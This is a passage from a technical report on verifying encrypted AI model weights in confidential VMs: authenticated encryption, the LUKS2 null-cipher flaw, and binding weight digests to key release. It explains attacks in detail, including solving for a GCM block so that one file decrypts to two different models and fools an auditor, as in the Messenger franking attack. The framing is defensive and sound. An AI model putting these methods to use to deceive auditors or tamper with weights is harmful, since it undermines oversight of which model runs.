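The loader doesn't have to process the segments in order. Hoang and Shen extended the security definition to programs that read only part of a large file, and the same property lets a loader split the work between processor cores. Before the model answers any prompts, the loader must confirm that it has every segment from 1 to 133,515 and that the last one passed authentication with the flag set to 1, because otherwise it could miss that the file was cut off.

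### Could a list of tags replace the digest?

A policy could record all 133,515 tags or, more practically, a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the list. Either would catch an operator who supplies an entire older version, because its tags differ. An operator without the key could not alter a segment and keep its tag valid, except by forgery.

The list of tags would not stop a dishonest distributor, who has the key and can build different segments with the same tags. Without the key, a storage company or customer could confirm that the list in the file matches the policy, but not that the tags belong to the encrypted weights stored beside them. With a SHA-256 digest of the whole encrypted file, they could check every byte.

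Tags locate damage more precisely than a digest of the whole file. When a tag fails, the loader can fetch that 1 MiB segment again, whereas a failed whole-file digest doesn't show which part of the 140 GB is damaged. A provider can get the same precision from ordinary hashes by hashing each segment and then hashing the list of results. The list would take about 4.3 MB, and the policy would need only the final 32-byte hash. Unlike a list of tags, the list of hashes would also detect changes made by someone with the key.

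### Encryption without authentication

Some systems leave out the tag. AES-CTR is roughly GCM without steps 4 to 6, and flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weights. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. An attacker who knows the layout of the file can damage a chosen weight without being able to read it.

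Naskar uses AES-CTR in TESSERA and calls the missing integrity check "a security-critical gap". An attacker who can write to the device's memory could degrade the model undetected, or cause it to misclassify particular inputs. Naskar suggests adding an authentication code to each 64-byte piece of memory and arranging the codes in a tree of hashes, with the top hash stored inside the chip. With pieces this small, a 16-byte code for each would add 25% to the size of the weights, before counting the tree. Naskar leaves the design and timing of this extension to future work.

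A cipher without tags is sometimes a reasonable choice. Tschofenig and colleagues describe small devices that decrypt firmware one sector at a time so that they can resume after an interruption. Each sector has to stay the same size, which leaves no space for a tag. The draft allows AES-CTR here but makes the image digest mandatory. A digest from a trusted source can replace the tag as protection against tampering, as long as the device verifies the digest before running anything.

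Linux disk encryption normally uses AES-XTS, which also adds no authentication tag. Changing a ciphertext block turns the corresponding 16 bytes of plaintext into unpredictable values, so an attacker can damage eight 16-bit weights at a time but cannot choose the result. Red Hat warns that the VM may not detect the change. An attacker with an earlier copy of the disk can also restore individual 16-byte blocks to their old contents.

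Linux has an experimental option that adds tags to disk encryption, but an attacker can restore an old tag together with the old data. Red Hat sees no good defence against this in Linux at present. Weights are easier to protect than a disk in regular use, whose correct digest changes with every write. The weights do not change after the provider encrypts them, so the provider can record one digest and expect it to match every time.

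### The LUKS2 header flaw

Authenticated weights can still be at risk if the settings for decrypting them are not authenticated. LUKS2, the standard format for encrypted disks on Linux, begins with a header that specifies the cipher. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that eight confidential computing projects trusted this header even though the host could change it: Cosmian VM, Flashbots, Oasis Protocol, Edgeless Systems, Dstack, Fortanix, Secret Network and Confidential Containers.

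The format's options include a "null cipher", which leaves data unencrypted. An attacker with write access to the disk could select it in the header. The confidential VM would then open the disk without an error and treat it as encrypted, but it would write its secrets in plaintext and accept whatever data the attacker had put there. If a model loader kept a copy of the decrypted weights on such a disk, it would expose them to the operator, even if the provider had delivered them with valid GCM tags.

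Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.5 out of 10 for Dstack, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* rates it 8.3 for Constellation, the Edgeless product.

The maintainers of cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens these disks, replied that LUKS was never meant to provide integrity in this setting and that older disks need the null cipher. Version 2.8.1 refuses it for the part of the header that protects the disk's key, if the disk has a password, but still allows it for the data itself. The projects therefore had to check the header themselves. Trail of Bits advises them to copy it into protected memory first, so that the host can't change it between the check and its use, and gives three ways to validate the copy:

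- Compute a message authentication code, a keyed tag for data that need not be secret, over the whole header. The firm recommends this where possible, and Flashbots and Fortanix adopted it.
- Read the settings in the header and accept only safe values. Edgeless, Oasis, Dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network chose this.
- Measure the header, without its random parts, and include the result in the attestation. A key service can then refuse to release keys to a VM with unsafe disk settings.

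Confidential Containers said that the affected feature was still in development and not in production use.

An encrypted weight file usually also has a header, which may give the cipher, segment size and salt. In the AES-GCM examples of Tschofenig and colleagues, the authentication tag also covers the cipher name. Their AES-CTR examples have no tag, so only the protection on the manifest prevents someone from changing the cipher name. A weight loader can avoid relying on the header for the cipher and segment size by fixing both in its own code, which the launch measurement covers, and rejecting any file that specifies different ones.

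## Can one encrypted file decrypt to two different models?

One encrypted file can decrypt to two different models if the party that encrypts it chooses both keys. AES-GCM does not tie a ciphertext to a single key, so a dishonest provider can build one file that passes every tag check under two keys and decrypts to different contents under each.

Suppose an auditor identifies models by ciphertext digest. The provider gives the auditor's TEE an encrypted file, C, and a key, K₁, that decrypts it to a well-behaved model, M₁. The auditor tests M₁ and publishes the file's digest, H(C). The production service then decrypts the same file with a second key, K₂, and gets a different model, M₂. A client who compares the service's ciphertext digest with the auditor's will find that they match, because both were computed from the same file.

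AES-GCM lacks key commitment. An algorithm has this property if it is hard to find two different keys that produce the same ciphertext, whatever the nonces, associated data and plaintexts (Bozhko, *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms*, RFC 9771, 2025). Full commitment extends this to all the inputs, so it is hard to find two different sets of key, nonce, associated data and plaintext that produce the same ciphertext. Bozhko lists envelope encryption, which wraps a data key under another key, among the applications where key commitment matters.

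### Making one tag valid under two keys

The GCM tag is a polynomial in the ciphertext blocks, plus a mask. Take a ciphertext with two blocks, B₁ and B₂, no associated data, and a final block L that states the length. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hash subkeys for the two keys, and E₁ and E₂ the masks. The tags are

T₁ = B₁·h₁³ ⊕ B₂·h₁² ⊕ L·h₁ ⊕ E₁

T₂ = B₁·h₂³ ⊕ B₂·h₂² ⊕ L·h₂ ⊕ E₂

The provider knows both keys, so it can calculate everything here except B₂, which it leaves free. Setting T₁ equal to T₂ and collecting the terms gives

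B₂·(h₁² ⊕ h₂²) = B₁·(h₁³ ⊕ h₂³) ⊕ L·(h₁ ⊕ h₂) ⊕ E₁ ⊕ E₂

Dividing by the bracket on the left gives B₂. This works unless h₁ = h₂, which has a probability of about 2^-128 for two unrelated keys.

A toy version with 4-bit blocks, where every block is a number from 0 to 15, can be checked by hand. Multiplication takes place in the field with 16 elements, using the polynomial x⁴ + x + 1. Let h₁ = 2, h₂ = 3, B₁ = 1, L = 1, E₁ = 9 and E₂ = 5. The bracket on the left is 4 ⊕ 5 = 1, so

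B₂ = (8 ⊕ 15) ⊕ (2 ⊕ 3) ⊕ (9 ⊕ 5) = 7 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 12 = 10

| Term | Under K₁ | Under K₂ |
|---|---|---|
| B₁·h³ | 8 | 15 |
| B₂·h² | 14 | 4 |
| L·h | 2 | 3 |
| Mask | 9 | 5 |
| Tag (XOR of the column) | 13 | 13 |

Cutting the file into segments does not prevent the attack. The provider needs one free block per segment, and together these blocks take up no more space than the tags. STREAM's numbered nonces do not prevent it either, because the provider can use the same nonces under both keys. With more free blocks, the provider can make a file valid under more keys. Kryptos Logic's *Faster Poly1305 key multicollisions* (2021) notes that, for GCM, finding such a file reduces to polynomial interpolation, which is fast even for many keys.

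### A working attack on Facebook Messenger

Facebook Messenger let users report abusive images in encrypted conversations. The sender's app encrypted each image with AES-GCM and computed a SHA-256 digest of the nonce and ciphertext. If the recipient reported the conversation, Facebook's servers fetched the encrypted image, checked the digest and decrypted the image with the key from the message.

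Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed in *Fast Message Franking* (2018) how a sender could get an abusive image past this system. They built a ciphertext that decrypted to a kitten under one key and to a salamander, standing in for the abusive image, under another. The sender uploads the ciphertext once, then sends two messages that refer to it, first with the kitten's key and then with the salamander's. The recipient sees both pictures. When the recipient reports them, the server treats the second as a duplicate because it has the same identifier and digest as the first, and includes only the kitten in the report.

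SHA-256 worked correctly throughout. The digest check would have caught an earlier attack on GCM, which produced two different ciphertexts with the same tag. Facebook paid the researchers a bounty and changed how its servers handle duplicates, but it kept AES-GCM because replacing it would have meant updating every user's app.

### Why the two models cannot overlap

Decrypting with either key XORs the same ciphertext with a different keystream. XORing the two plaintexts therefore cancels the ciphertext:

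M₁ ⊕ M₂ = S(K₁, N) ⊕ S(K₂, N)

*TimeCryption* (Kölbl and Albertini, 2021) gives this equation as the condition for controlling both outputs at once. Once the provider fixes the keys and nonce, choosing a byte of M₁ determines the byte of M₂ at the same position, which will look random.

The provider can search for keys or nonces that give the right values, but only for a few bytes. Matching b chosen bits takes about 2^b attempts if it varies the nonce, or about 2^(b/2) if it varies both keys and looks for a match between two lists. Dodis and colleagues needed four matching bytes. They found a suitable nonce in about three hours on a desktop processor, and estimate that varying the keys would have taken about 2^17 encryptions. Matching eight 16-bit weights, or 128 bits, would take about 2^64 attempts by varying both keys. Two 256-bit keys and a 96-bit nonce have 2^608 combinations in total,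 so even an unlimited search would be expected to match only about 76 bytes in one GCM message.

A provider therefore cannot take a tested model, change one layer and encrypt both versions in the same bytes. Each model needs its own part of the file, and the loader must ignore the other model's part, which decrypts to noise. Even layers the models share must appear twice, so two 140 GB models would need a file of about 280 GB.

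Many file formats let software ignore part of a file. In the Messenger attack, the salamander was a JPEG and the kitten a BMP, another image format. JPEG files can contain comments, which image viewers skip, and BMP viewers ignore anything after the end of the image. The researchers put the encrypted kitten near the start of the file, where it decrypted to a meaningless comment in the JPEG. The salamander came after it, where it decrypted to noise that the BMP viewer ignored. A second JPEG comment hid the free block that made the tags match. JPEG comments can't exceed about 64 KB, so the kitten had to be small, and its file was 9,502 bytes.

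*How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the method with a tool that supports PDFs, Windows programs, DICOM medical images and other formats. Kölbl and Albertini also demonstrate it on two JPEGs, so both files can have the same format. The PDF of their paper turns into a working PDF viewer if the reader encrypts it with one key and decrypts it with another.

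None of these examples is a pair of AI models, so we can only infer how well the attack would work on weights. A file that contained only weights in a fixed order would resist it, because the second key would turn every weight into noise. A format with a table listing where each group of weights begins would be more vulnerable if the loader reads only the listed parts. But if the table is text at the start of the file, the same bytes must decrypt to readable text under both keys, and matching even 40 chosen characters would take about 2^160 attempts.

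ZIP archives look easier to exploit because their table of contents is at the end and, according to Kölbl and Albertini, they can start at any position in a file. PyTorch saves models as ZIP archives by default. Two such archives could probably fit in one ciphertext if the loader accepted the unused data.

A loader can make the attack harder by rejecting files that contain bytes outside the listed weights, contain weights the model does not use, or are much larger than the model requires. The check for unused weights matters because a provider could label the noise as an extra group of weights. These checks depend on the file format, though, and a mistake in any of them could let the attack through.

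### Who could carry out the attack

An outsider who knows neither key cannot realistically make one encrypted file that decrypts to two different models. Chan and Rogaway proved in *On Committing Authenticated-Encryption* (2022) that ordinary authenticated encryption makes such collisions unlikely when both keys are random and secret.

They also found an attack on GCM that requires only one known key. An operator could take the provider's real ciphertext and tag, choose its own key, and calculate a block of associated data that makes the tag valid under that key. The resulting plaintext would be noise that the operator could not control, so it could not substitute a working model this way, but it could make a loader accept the noise as authentic. A loader can prevent this by taking the associated data from its policy, not from the operator's storage.

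The provider is the main concern because it normally generates the keys. It might not need to tell the service to switch models. Kölbl and Albertini point out that some systems with several valid keys try each one, newest first, until the authentication tag verifies. If a loader worked this way, adding K₂ to its list of keys would change which model it loads without changing the file.

Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart used the same weakness in 2021 to recover passwords. They built ciphertexts that were valid under many candidate keys, sent them to a server and observed whether decryption succeeded. Each result ruled out a group of passwords. The attack needs a set of keys small enough to search. It therefore does not threaten a random 256-bit data key, but a provider should not derive the data key from a password.

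### A ciphertext digest and a key commitment fix the plaintext

The ciphertext digest does not determine the key, so the remedy is to fix the key too. Suppose a policy specifies H(C) and H(K, N), where K and N have fixed lengths, and the loader's code fixes the cipher and segment layout. Any two loads that match both digests will then produce the same weights, unless someone has found a collision in H.

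To prove this, suppose one load uses C, K and N, and another uses C′, K′ and N′.

1. Both files match the ciphertext digest, so H(C) = H(C′). Without a collision, C = C′.
2. Both keys and nonces match the commitment, so H(K, N) = H(K′, N′). Without a collision, K = K′ and N = N′.
3. Decryption is deterministic, so the same inputs give the same output. Therefore M = M′.

If the file contains the nonces, H(C) already covers them, so H(K) is enough. The same applies if the file contains a prefix or salt from which the loader derives the nonces and segment keys. If the provider encrypts different parts of the model under different keys, the commitment has to cover all the keys. In AES-GCM, the associated data affects whether the tag is valid but not what the ciphertext decrypts to, so the proof does not need it. If a cipher's associated data did affect the plaintext, the policy would have to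 fix that data too.

Chan and Rogaway use the reasoning in step 3, that a ciphertext can come from only one message once the key, nonce and associated data are fixed, to prove that their encryption scheme is secure. The proof above does not depend on the tag, so it also applies to AES-CTR.

In the audit example, the auditor's TEE would hash the key it received and attest to H(C) and H(K) along with the test results. The production loader would hash its own key and stop if the result differed from H(K). The provider could not use K₂ without finding a SHA-256 collision. Publishing H(K) does not let anyone work out a randomly generated 256-bit key.

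Facebook already had the attachment's digest and its key, which together identified the picture, because each message committed the sender to both. But when the server removed duplicates, it compared only the encrypted attachments, so it treated two pictures with the same ciphertext as one.

### Choosing a remedy

Committing encryption builds the key commitment into the ciphertext, so H(C) alone fixes the plaintext. Other common ciphers do not necessarily provide this. *Efficient Schemes for Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Hoang, 2022) lists ChaCha20/Poly1305 and OCB alongside GCM as schemes that do not commit to the key. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks* (Menda, Len and colleagues) extends the attacks on commitment to CCM, EAX and SIV.

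Bellare and Hoang repair GCM by changing the last step of the tag calculation. Instead of masking the polynomial's result, S, their version combines it with the nonce and counter to get V, then computes

T = AES_K(V) ⊕ V

The free block now affects the input to AES, so the provider cannot find it by solving a linear equation. The ciphertext does not get longer, but about 2^64 operations are enough to defeat a 128-bit tag. The first public SHA-1 collision took roughly that much computation, and a large AI company could afford it.

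Chan and Rogaway's scheme, CTX, replaces the tag T with H(K, N, A, T). This commits to the key, nonce, associated data and message, and the extra hashing takes the same time however long the message is. They recommend a 160-bit tag, which raises the work needed for an attack to about 2^80 operations. A provider worried about its customers' trust could use the full 256 bits of SHA-256, which adds 12 bytes per tag.

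A segmented file needs only one commitment if all its segments use the same key. Zoom's *C.2. Decryption* describes such a format. The software hashes the caller's key and a random nonce with SHA-512, uses the first 32 bytes as the encryption key, and compares the other 32 with a commitment at the front of the file. It decrypts the segments with ordinary AES-GCM only after this check. The commitment would add 32 bytes to a 140 GB weight file.

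Kölbl and Albertini describe another method, which is to put zeros at the start of the plaintext and check for them after decryption. Both plaintexts can start with zeros only if the two keystreams are identical there. With 32 bytes of zeros, finding two such keys would take around 2^128 attempts. Albertini and colleagues warn that this method needs a separate analysis for each cipher.

Standards for committing encryption are still in development. *DNDK-GCM* (Gueron, 2026), an internet draft from March 2026, proposes a version of AES-GCM with optional key commitment. NIST included support for key commitment in its proposed requirements for "accordions", a new family of encryption modes for inputs of varying length. *Key Committing Security of HCTR2, Revisited* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since improved both the known attacks and the security proofs for the key commitment of a scheme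 built from HCTR2, the design behind NIST's accordions. The wider GCM that NIST plans may not commit to the key either. If its tag is still a polynomial in the ciphertext blocks, a provider could solve for a free block in the same way.

A provider that already has AES-GCM files can keep them and publish a hash of the key. Google chose this fix for Subscribe with Google, its newspaper subscription service, after finding the problem during design. Without the hash, according to Kölbl and Albertini, a publisher could have served different content to different users from the same ciphertext.

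The plaintext digest prevents the attack without any commitment to the key, because M₁ and M₂ have different digests.

| | Committing encryption | Ciphertext digest and key hash | Plaintext digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy names | H(C) | H(C) and H(K) | H(M) |
| Existing AES-GCM files | Need new encryption | Work unchanged | Work unchanged |
| Loader can detect a second key | Before decryption | Before decryption | After decrypting all the weights |
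| New data key | New H(C) | New H(C) and H(K) | No change |

An auditor who has already tested a model can use any of the three methods to show that the production service loads the same weights, but only the plaintext digest still works after the provider re-encrypts the model.

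## How is a digest tied to the release of the key?

A digest in a policy has no effect until a program compares it with the file's digest and stops if they differ. The key broker cannot make this comparison because it never receives the weights. It has to rely on software inside the TEE, either to report a digest before receiving the key or to check one afterwards.

### NVIDIA's key-release flow

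NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on self-hosted virtual machines (VMs), updated in June 2026, splits the work between the model provider and the operator. The provider builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. It then uploads the keys and the policy to a key management service on the customer's premises. The operator configures the firmware, the host operating system and the GPUs, and starts the VM from the provider's image.

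In the flow NVIDIA describes, the verifier rejects evidence that is out of date, comes from unexpected firmware or an unexpected image, or shows a disabled security feature or an unapproved GPU state. The key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key. The VM reads the weights only after that.

None of these steps compares a digest of the weights with an expected value. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the provider to register the SHA-256 digest of the VM image before the broker releases any production key, but that digest identifies the software. An entry in NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says that a new model or model key changes the "artifact digest, key ID, or release policy", and tells the provider to register the new details. The entry does not specify whether the artifact digest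 is of the encrypted or the decrypted file, and it does not make a matching digest a condition for releasing the key.

The nine tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* also focus on the machine. They cover conditions such as an unapproved image, altered launch settings and a GPU in the wrong mode, but none covers an operator swapping the weight file. The closest is a test of model or key rotation, which passes if the VM can use the new model and can no longer get the retired key. Rotation protects against the use of an old model only if the provider encrypted that model under a different key and has retired that key.

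The launch checks cover the weights when the provider puts the encrypted file inside the VM image, which NVIDIA allows. The acceptance tests require the broker to refuse a VM whose disk image differs from the approved build, so changing the encrypted weights would change the image and stop the broker from releasing the key. The checks do not cover weights that the VM mounts or downloads separately.

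NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a version of the architecture for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In this version, the model provider still builds the software that runs the model, but the operator and a confidential computing vendor control the protected VM and the broker's configuration. If the operator could edit the broker's reference values without anyone else's approval, it could approve its own loader and get the key. Adding a weight digest to the same configuration would not help, because the operator could edit that too. A model provider who adopts this version needs a veto over changes to the broker's policy.

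### Four places to put the digest

A provider that wants the policy to cover the weights too can put the expected digest in the VM's launch configuration, in a reference value for a runtime register, in the record that holds the key, or in the policy for a second attestation.

| Where the expected digest is | Which digest | What happens if the operator supplies the wrong file |
|---|---|---|
| Launch configuration | Either | The VM gets the key but cannot load the file |
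| Runtime register | Ciphertext | The VM does not get the key |
| Key record | Ciphertext | The VM does not get the key |
| Second attestation | Plaintext | The VM gets the key but cannot serve clients |

The plaintext digest appears only in the rows where the VM gets the key first, since it has to decrypt the weights before it can hash them.

### In the launch configuration

This method makes the digest part of what the hardware measures when the VM starts.

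1. The provider computes the digest and writes it into the VM's launch configuration.
2. The operator starts the VM. The hardware measures the configuration together with the code that will enforce the digest.
3. The verifier compares the result with a reference value that the provider calculated for this code and this digest.
4. If they match, the broker releases the key.
5. The VM checks the weights against the digest as it loads them, and stops if they differ.

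The confidential inference company Tinfoil (2026) uses this method in Modelwrap, a system it published in February and updated in June. Modelwrap is mainly meant to let clients confirm that the service is running the exact model it advertises.

Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It arranges them in a fixed directory structure and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then cuts the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which each level contains the hashes of the level below. The root hash at the top changes if any block changes.

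A 4 KB block has space for 128 hashes of 32 bytes each. A 140 GB image contains about 34.2 million blocks, so the tree needs the following numbers of hash blocks:

34,179,688 ÷ 128 → 267,029

267,029 ÷ 128 → 2,087

2,087 ÷ 128 → 17

17 ÷ 128 → 1

These 269,134 blocks take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the image, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. To check one block of weights, the VM computes at most five hashes, one for the block and one for a hash block at each level. It does not have to read the rest of the file.

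Tinfoil passes the root hash to the VM on the kernel's command line, a list of settings that the kernel reads when it starts. The launch measurement includes this line. A Linux feature called dm-verity then checks each block as the inference software reads it from disk. If a block does not match, the software gets a read error instead of the data. The inference software needs no changes.

Checking on every read also prevents the operator from replacing the file after an initial check. Tinfoil rejected the simpler method of verifying a signature on the files after downloading them, because a malicious host could alter the disk afterward. It also kept the weights out of the VM image so that one image could serve many models.

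In Tinfoil's tests on a fast drive with nothing cached in memory, loading took about 80% longer with verification. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to make verified reads about 35% faster. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer affects speed. The image only needs to be prepared once, which took 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554 GB one.

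The root hash depends on the block size and the layout of the disk image as well as the weight files, so it differs from the files' SHA-256 digest. To check a public model, a client has to run Modelwrap on the same version of the files and compare root hashes. Clients cannot rebuild the image of a private model, but they can see whether its root hash has changed since their last visit.

The owner of a private model can also hide the weights from Tinfoil by encrypting the disk with dm-crypt, the standard Linux tool, and giving the key only to the attested VM. Tinfoil does not explain whether the hash tree covers the disk before or after encryption, and this determines what the root hash proves:

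- **Tree over the decrypted image:** The VM decrypts each block and then checks it. The root hash is a type of plaintext digest.
- **Tree over the encrypted disk:** The VM checks each block and then decrypts it. The root hash is a type of ciphertext digest.

A dm-verity tree over either the encrypted or the decrypted image works with key release, because the VM needs only the expected root hash at launch. If the tree covers the decrypted image, a broker can require a particular plaintext root hash before anyone has decrypted the weights, and rely on dm-verity to enforce it later.

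The provider has to trust the hardware's measurement and the code that enforces the digest. The operator supplies the command line, so it could start the VM with an older model's root hash and disk. The launch measurement would then be the one for the older model, and the broker would refuse to release the key only if the provider had removed that measurement from the policy.

The main inconvenience is the number of reference values. If the hardware combines the image and the command line in one measurement, a provider that supports three versions of its VM image and five models needs 15 reference values, and a sixth model adds three more.

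Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running Kubernetes workloads in TEEs, has another place for such a digest, a configuration file called initdata. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by kvant, a cloud company that has tested the project with IBM Research, describes how the operator attaches this file when starting a workload. The attestation report covers the file's hash. If an administrator edits initdata, its hash no longer matches the reference values and the broker releases no secrets.

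kvant uses initdata for the rules on what the host may ask the VM to do, the rules for checking signatures on software images, and the address and certificate of the key broker. A provider could add the digest of the weights, but it would also have to write the code that enforces it. The signature rules are a useful model here, because software inside the VM applies them when it downloads an image and refuses to start the workload if the signature is missing or invalid.

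### In a runtime register

The VM can also hash the encrypted file before it asks for the key, and include the result in its attestation.

1. The operator starts a VM with the approved loader and gives it the encrypted file.
2. The loader computes the ciphertext digest, H(C).
3. It adds the digest to a runtime register.
4. The VM sends the broker an attestation that includes both the launch measurement and the register.
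5. The broker releases the key if both match the policy.
6. The loader decrypts the bytes it hashed.

If the register starts at R₀, usually all zeros, its value after step 3 is

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(C))

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The policy therefore needs R₁, or a rule for calculating it from H(C). If the loader also records another file, such as the one that divides text into the units the model reads, with digest d, the register becomes

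R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ d)

Recording the files in the opposite order would give a different value, so the loader has to follow a fixed order.

The broker must also check the launch measurement, because an altered loader could write the approved digest into the register without reading the file.

For a large model, step 6 requires the loader to keep the whole 140 GB file in protected memory between hashing and decryption. The loader could instead hash each 1 MiB segment, keep the 4.3 MB list of hashes in protected memory, and record a hash of the list in the register. After receiving the key, it would read each segment again and compare its hash with the list before decrypting it. The loader would read the file twice, but the operator could not replace a segment between the two reads without detection.

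Before the key is released, the operator can swap in only a file whose digest is still on the approved list, which could include an older model whose digest the provider forgot to remove. Re-encrypting the same weights requires a new register value but doesn't change the launch measurement. The provider with three VM images and five models now needs three launch measurements and five register values, or eight instead of 15, as long as any approved image may load any model.

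A provider can build this method from existing features of Amazon's cloud. Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines, let software inside the enclave extend some of the measurement registers. A key policy in AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service, can require particular values in those registers before the service decrypts anything for the enclave. Neither feature hashes model weights automatically, so the provider's loader has to do it.

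Some hardware lacks runtime registers. The VM configuration in NVIDIA's Appendix A uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the VM at launch but has no registers of its own for later measurements. Its attestation reports do have a 64-byte field that software in the VM can fill. The loader could put this value there:

H(nonce ‖ temporary public key ‖ H(C))

The VM would send the broker the report, the public key and the digest. The broker would recompute the hash using the verifier's nonce and compare it with the field in the report. A match would show that one VM supplied all three values, so the operator could not combine a digest from one VM with the public key of another.

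Either version would require reordering the steps in NVIDIA's flow, because its VM reads the model after receiving the key. The loader would have to fetch the encrypted file first, so an unapproved VM could waste time and network capacity downloading 140 GB before the broker refused to release the key.

### In the key record

The provider can attach the digest to the key instead of keeping a separate list of approved digests. One way is to use the digest as associated data when wrapping the data key.

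1. The provider encrypts the weights with a new data key, K, and computes H(C).
2. It wraps the key with the digest as associated data: W = Enc(KEK, N, H(C), K). It stores W outside the weight file, since the file's digest has to exist first.
3. The loader hashes the file it received, giving a digest d, and sends d and W to the broker with its attestation.
4. The broker checks the attestation and tries to unwrap W with d as the associated data.
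5. If d = H(C), the broker encrypts K for the VM and sends it. If not, authentication fails and the broker has no key to send.

AWS KMS can tie a digest to the release of a key through an encryption context, a set of readable labels that the service uses as associated data. A provider could include the ciphertext digest among the labels when it encrypts the data key. AWS KMS would then decrypt the data key only if the request contained the same digest.

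In a simpler version, the broker looks up each key in a table by the digest of its file. Trustee, the key-release software of the Confidential Containers project, identifies each secret by a path, so a provider could include the digest in the path. The table gives weaker protection than wrapping if someone can edit it, because they could move a key to a different digest. With wrapping, they would also need the key encryption key to make that change.

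Both variants depend on the loader computing the digest from the file. If it copied the digest from a label stored beside the file, the operator could pair version 7's label with version 6's file. The broker would then release the key for version 7, and version 6 would load if the provider had encrypted both with the same data key.

A correct digest in this method does not show that the file is current. An operator can still supply all of version 6 with that version's wrapped key. Unless the provider has retired that key, the broker needs a rule that allows only version 7.

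According to kvant, Trustee uses an attestation policy to decide whether a VM is trustworthy and a separate resource policy to decide which secrets a trustworthy VM may have. The rule about version 7 belongs in the resource policy, because a VM can run approved software and still have an old model. kvant notes that resource policies range from ones that release secrets freely during development to ones that control each secret separately. A provider that leaves the development policy in place would lose the protection against old models.

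Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the usual method of key release in ordinary Kubernetes. A workload identifies itself to a secrets broker with an account object, and the broker relies on the cluster's control software to assign that object correctly. This method is unsuitable for weights that the operator must not read, because the operator runs the control software and could assign an approved identity to any program.

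The provider also has to trust the broker, which can unwrap every key. Someone who controlled the broker could release keys without checking any digest, so kvant runs Trustee in a separate TEE on an IBM mainframe platform to keep the administrators of the main cluster from altering it.

The VM must also confirm that the key comes from the right broker, because an operator could send its own key for a different model. If the broker compares the digest, whether with a register or a key record, an operator can avoid the comparison by using a false broker. In Modelwrap, the VM makes the comparison, so a false broker cannot make it accept a different disk.

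kvant's use of initdata addresses this problem by fixing the real broker's address and certificate. An operator who changes them also changes the attestation. The real broker would notice, but the VM would no longer be contacting it. A client would have to check the attestation before sending a prompt, or it could unknowingly use the operator's model.

Updating a key record is fairly easy. A provider that re-encrypts the weights must create one new wrapped key, which it can send with the new file, and add the new digest to any list of current versions. To change the key encryption key, the provider wraps the data key again with the same digest. Neither change affects the launch measurement.

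### In a second attestation

A policy that names the plaintext digest can let the VM decrypt the weights but keep it from serving clients until the digest matches.

1. The broker releases the data key to a VM with an approved loader.
2. The loader decrypts the weights and computes H(M).
3. The VM creates a key pair for encrypted connections. It produces a new attestation that covers H(M) and the public key.
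4. A verifier compares H(M) with the digest in the policy.
5. If they match, the VM receives a certificate or other credentials that clients recognise.

Clients can also check the attestation themselves, without credentials from the broker. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* and *Attestable Audits* describe systems that work this way. Broker credentials are more convenient for clients that cannot process attestations, such as ordinary web browsers.

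The VM already has the data key by the second attestation, so that attestation protects the client but does not keep the weights secret. Their secrecy depends on the approved loader.

The attestation has to cover the public key that the client will use. If it covered only H(M), an operator could run one VM with the right model, copy its attestation, and direct the client to another machine. For the same reason, the encrypted connection has to end inside the VM. kvant warns that Kubernetes can be set up to decrypt traffic on the host before passing it to the protected VM, which would let the operator read the prompts. The operator could then also send the prompts to a different model.

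Credentials have a weakness that direct attestation does not. An operator that controls the service's internet domain can probably get a second certificate for the same name from a public certificate authority and install it on an unapproved machine. A browser would accept either certificate. The credentials therefore need to come from an authority that issues them only after the second attestation, and clients have to reject certificates from any other authority.

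*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) extends this idea by proposing that every answer be signed, so that a client can connect it to a particular model version. This individual Internet-Draft expired in October 2026. A signature on an answer proves little about the model unless the signing key is inside the TEE and the software uses it only after checking the weights. An operator who has the key can sign answers from any model.

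Of the four methods, this one needs the fewest changes when the provider replaces its keys, because H(M) and the launch measurement stay the same. A new model needs one new digest in the policy. A loader that can switch models without restarting must also repeat the attestation, because the earlier evidence describes only the weights loaded at the time.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), that records the identity of the weights and the conditions for releasing their key in one document. It is a developer preview, with software for Python and a set of tests.

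The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. In the article for the Agentic AI Foundation, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software, along with the hardware evidence the broker requires.

The broker in Siddique's example has a fixed record of which manifest to accept. Without that record, an attacker could write a manifest for different software and produce valid signatures for it with their own keys. A weight digest needs the same protection, because an operator who can supply both the file and the expected digest can make any file match.

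The exchange with the broker resembles NVIDIA's, but WCM also limits how long the permission lasts. The VM must renew it at regular intervals or else stop serving and erase its key. A provider could use this to withdraw an old model from machines that are already running it, which none of the four methods can do on its own. However, the provider has to trust the VM's software to stop and erase the key. Siddique points out that a Python program changing its status to "stopped" does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

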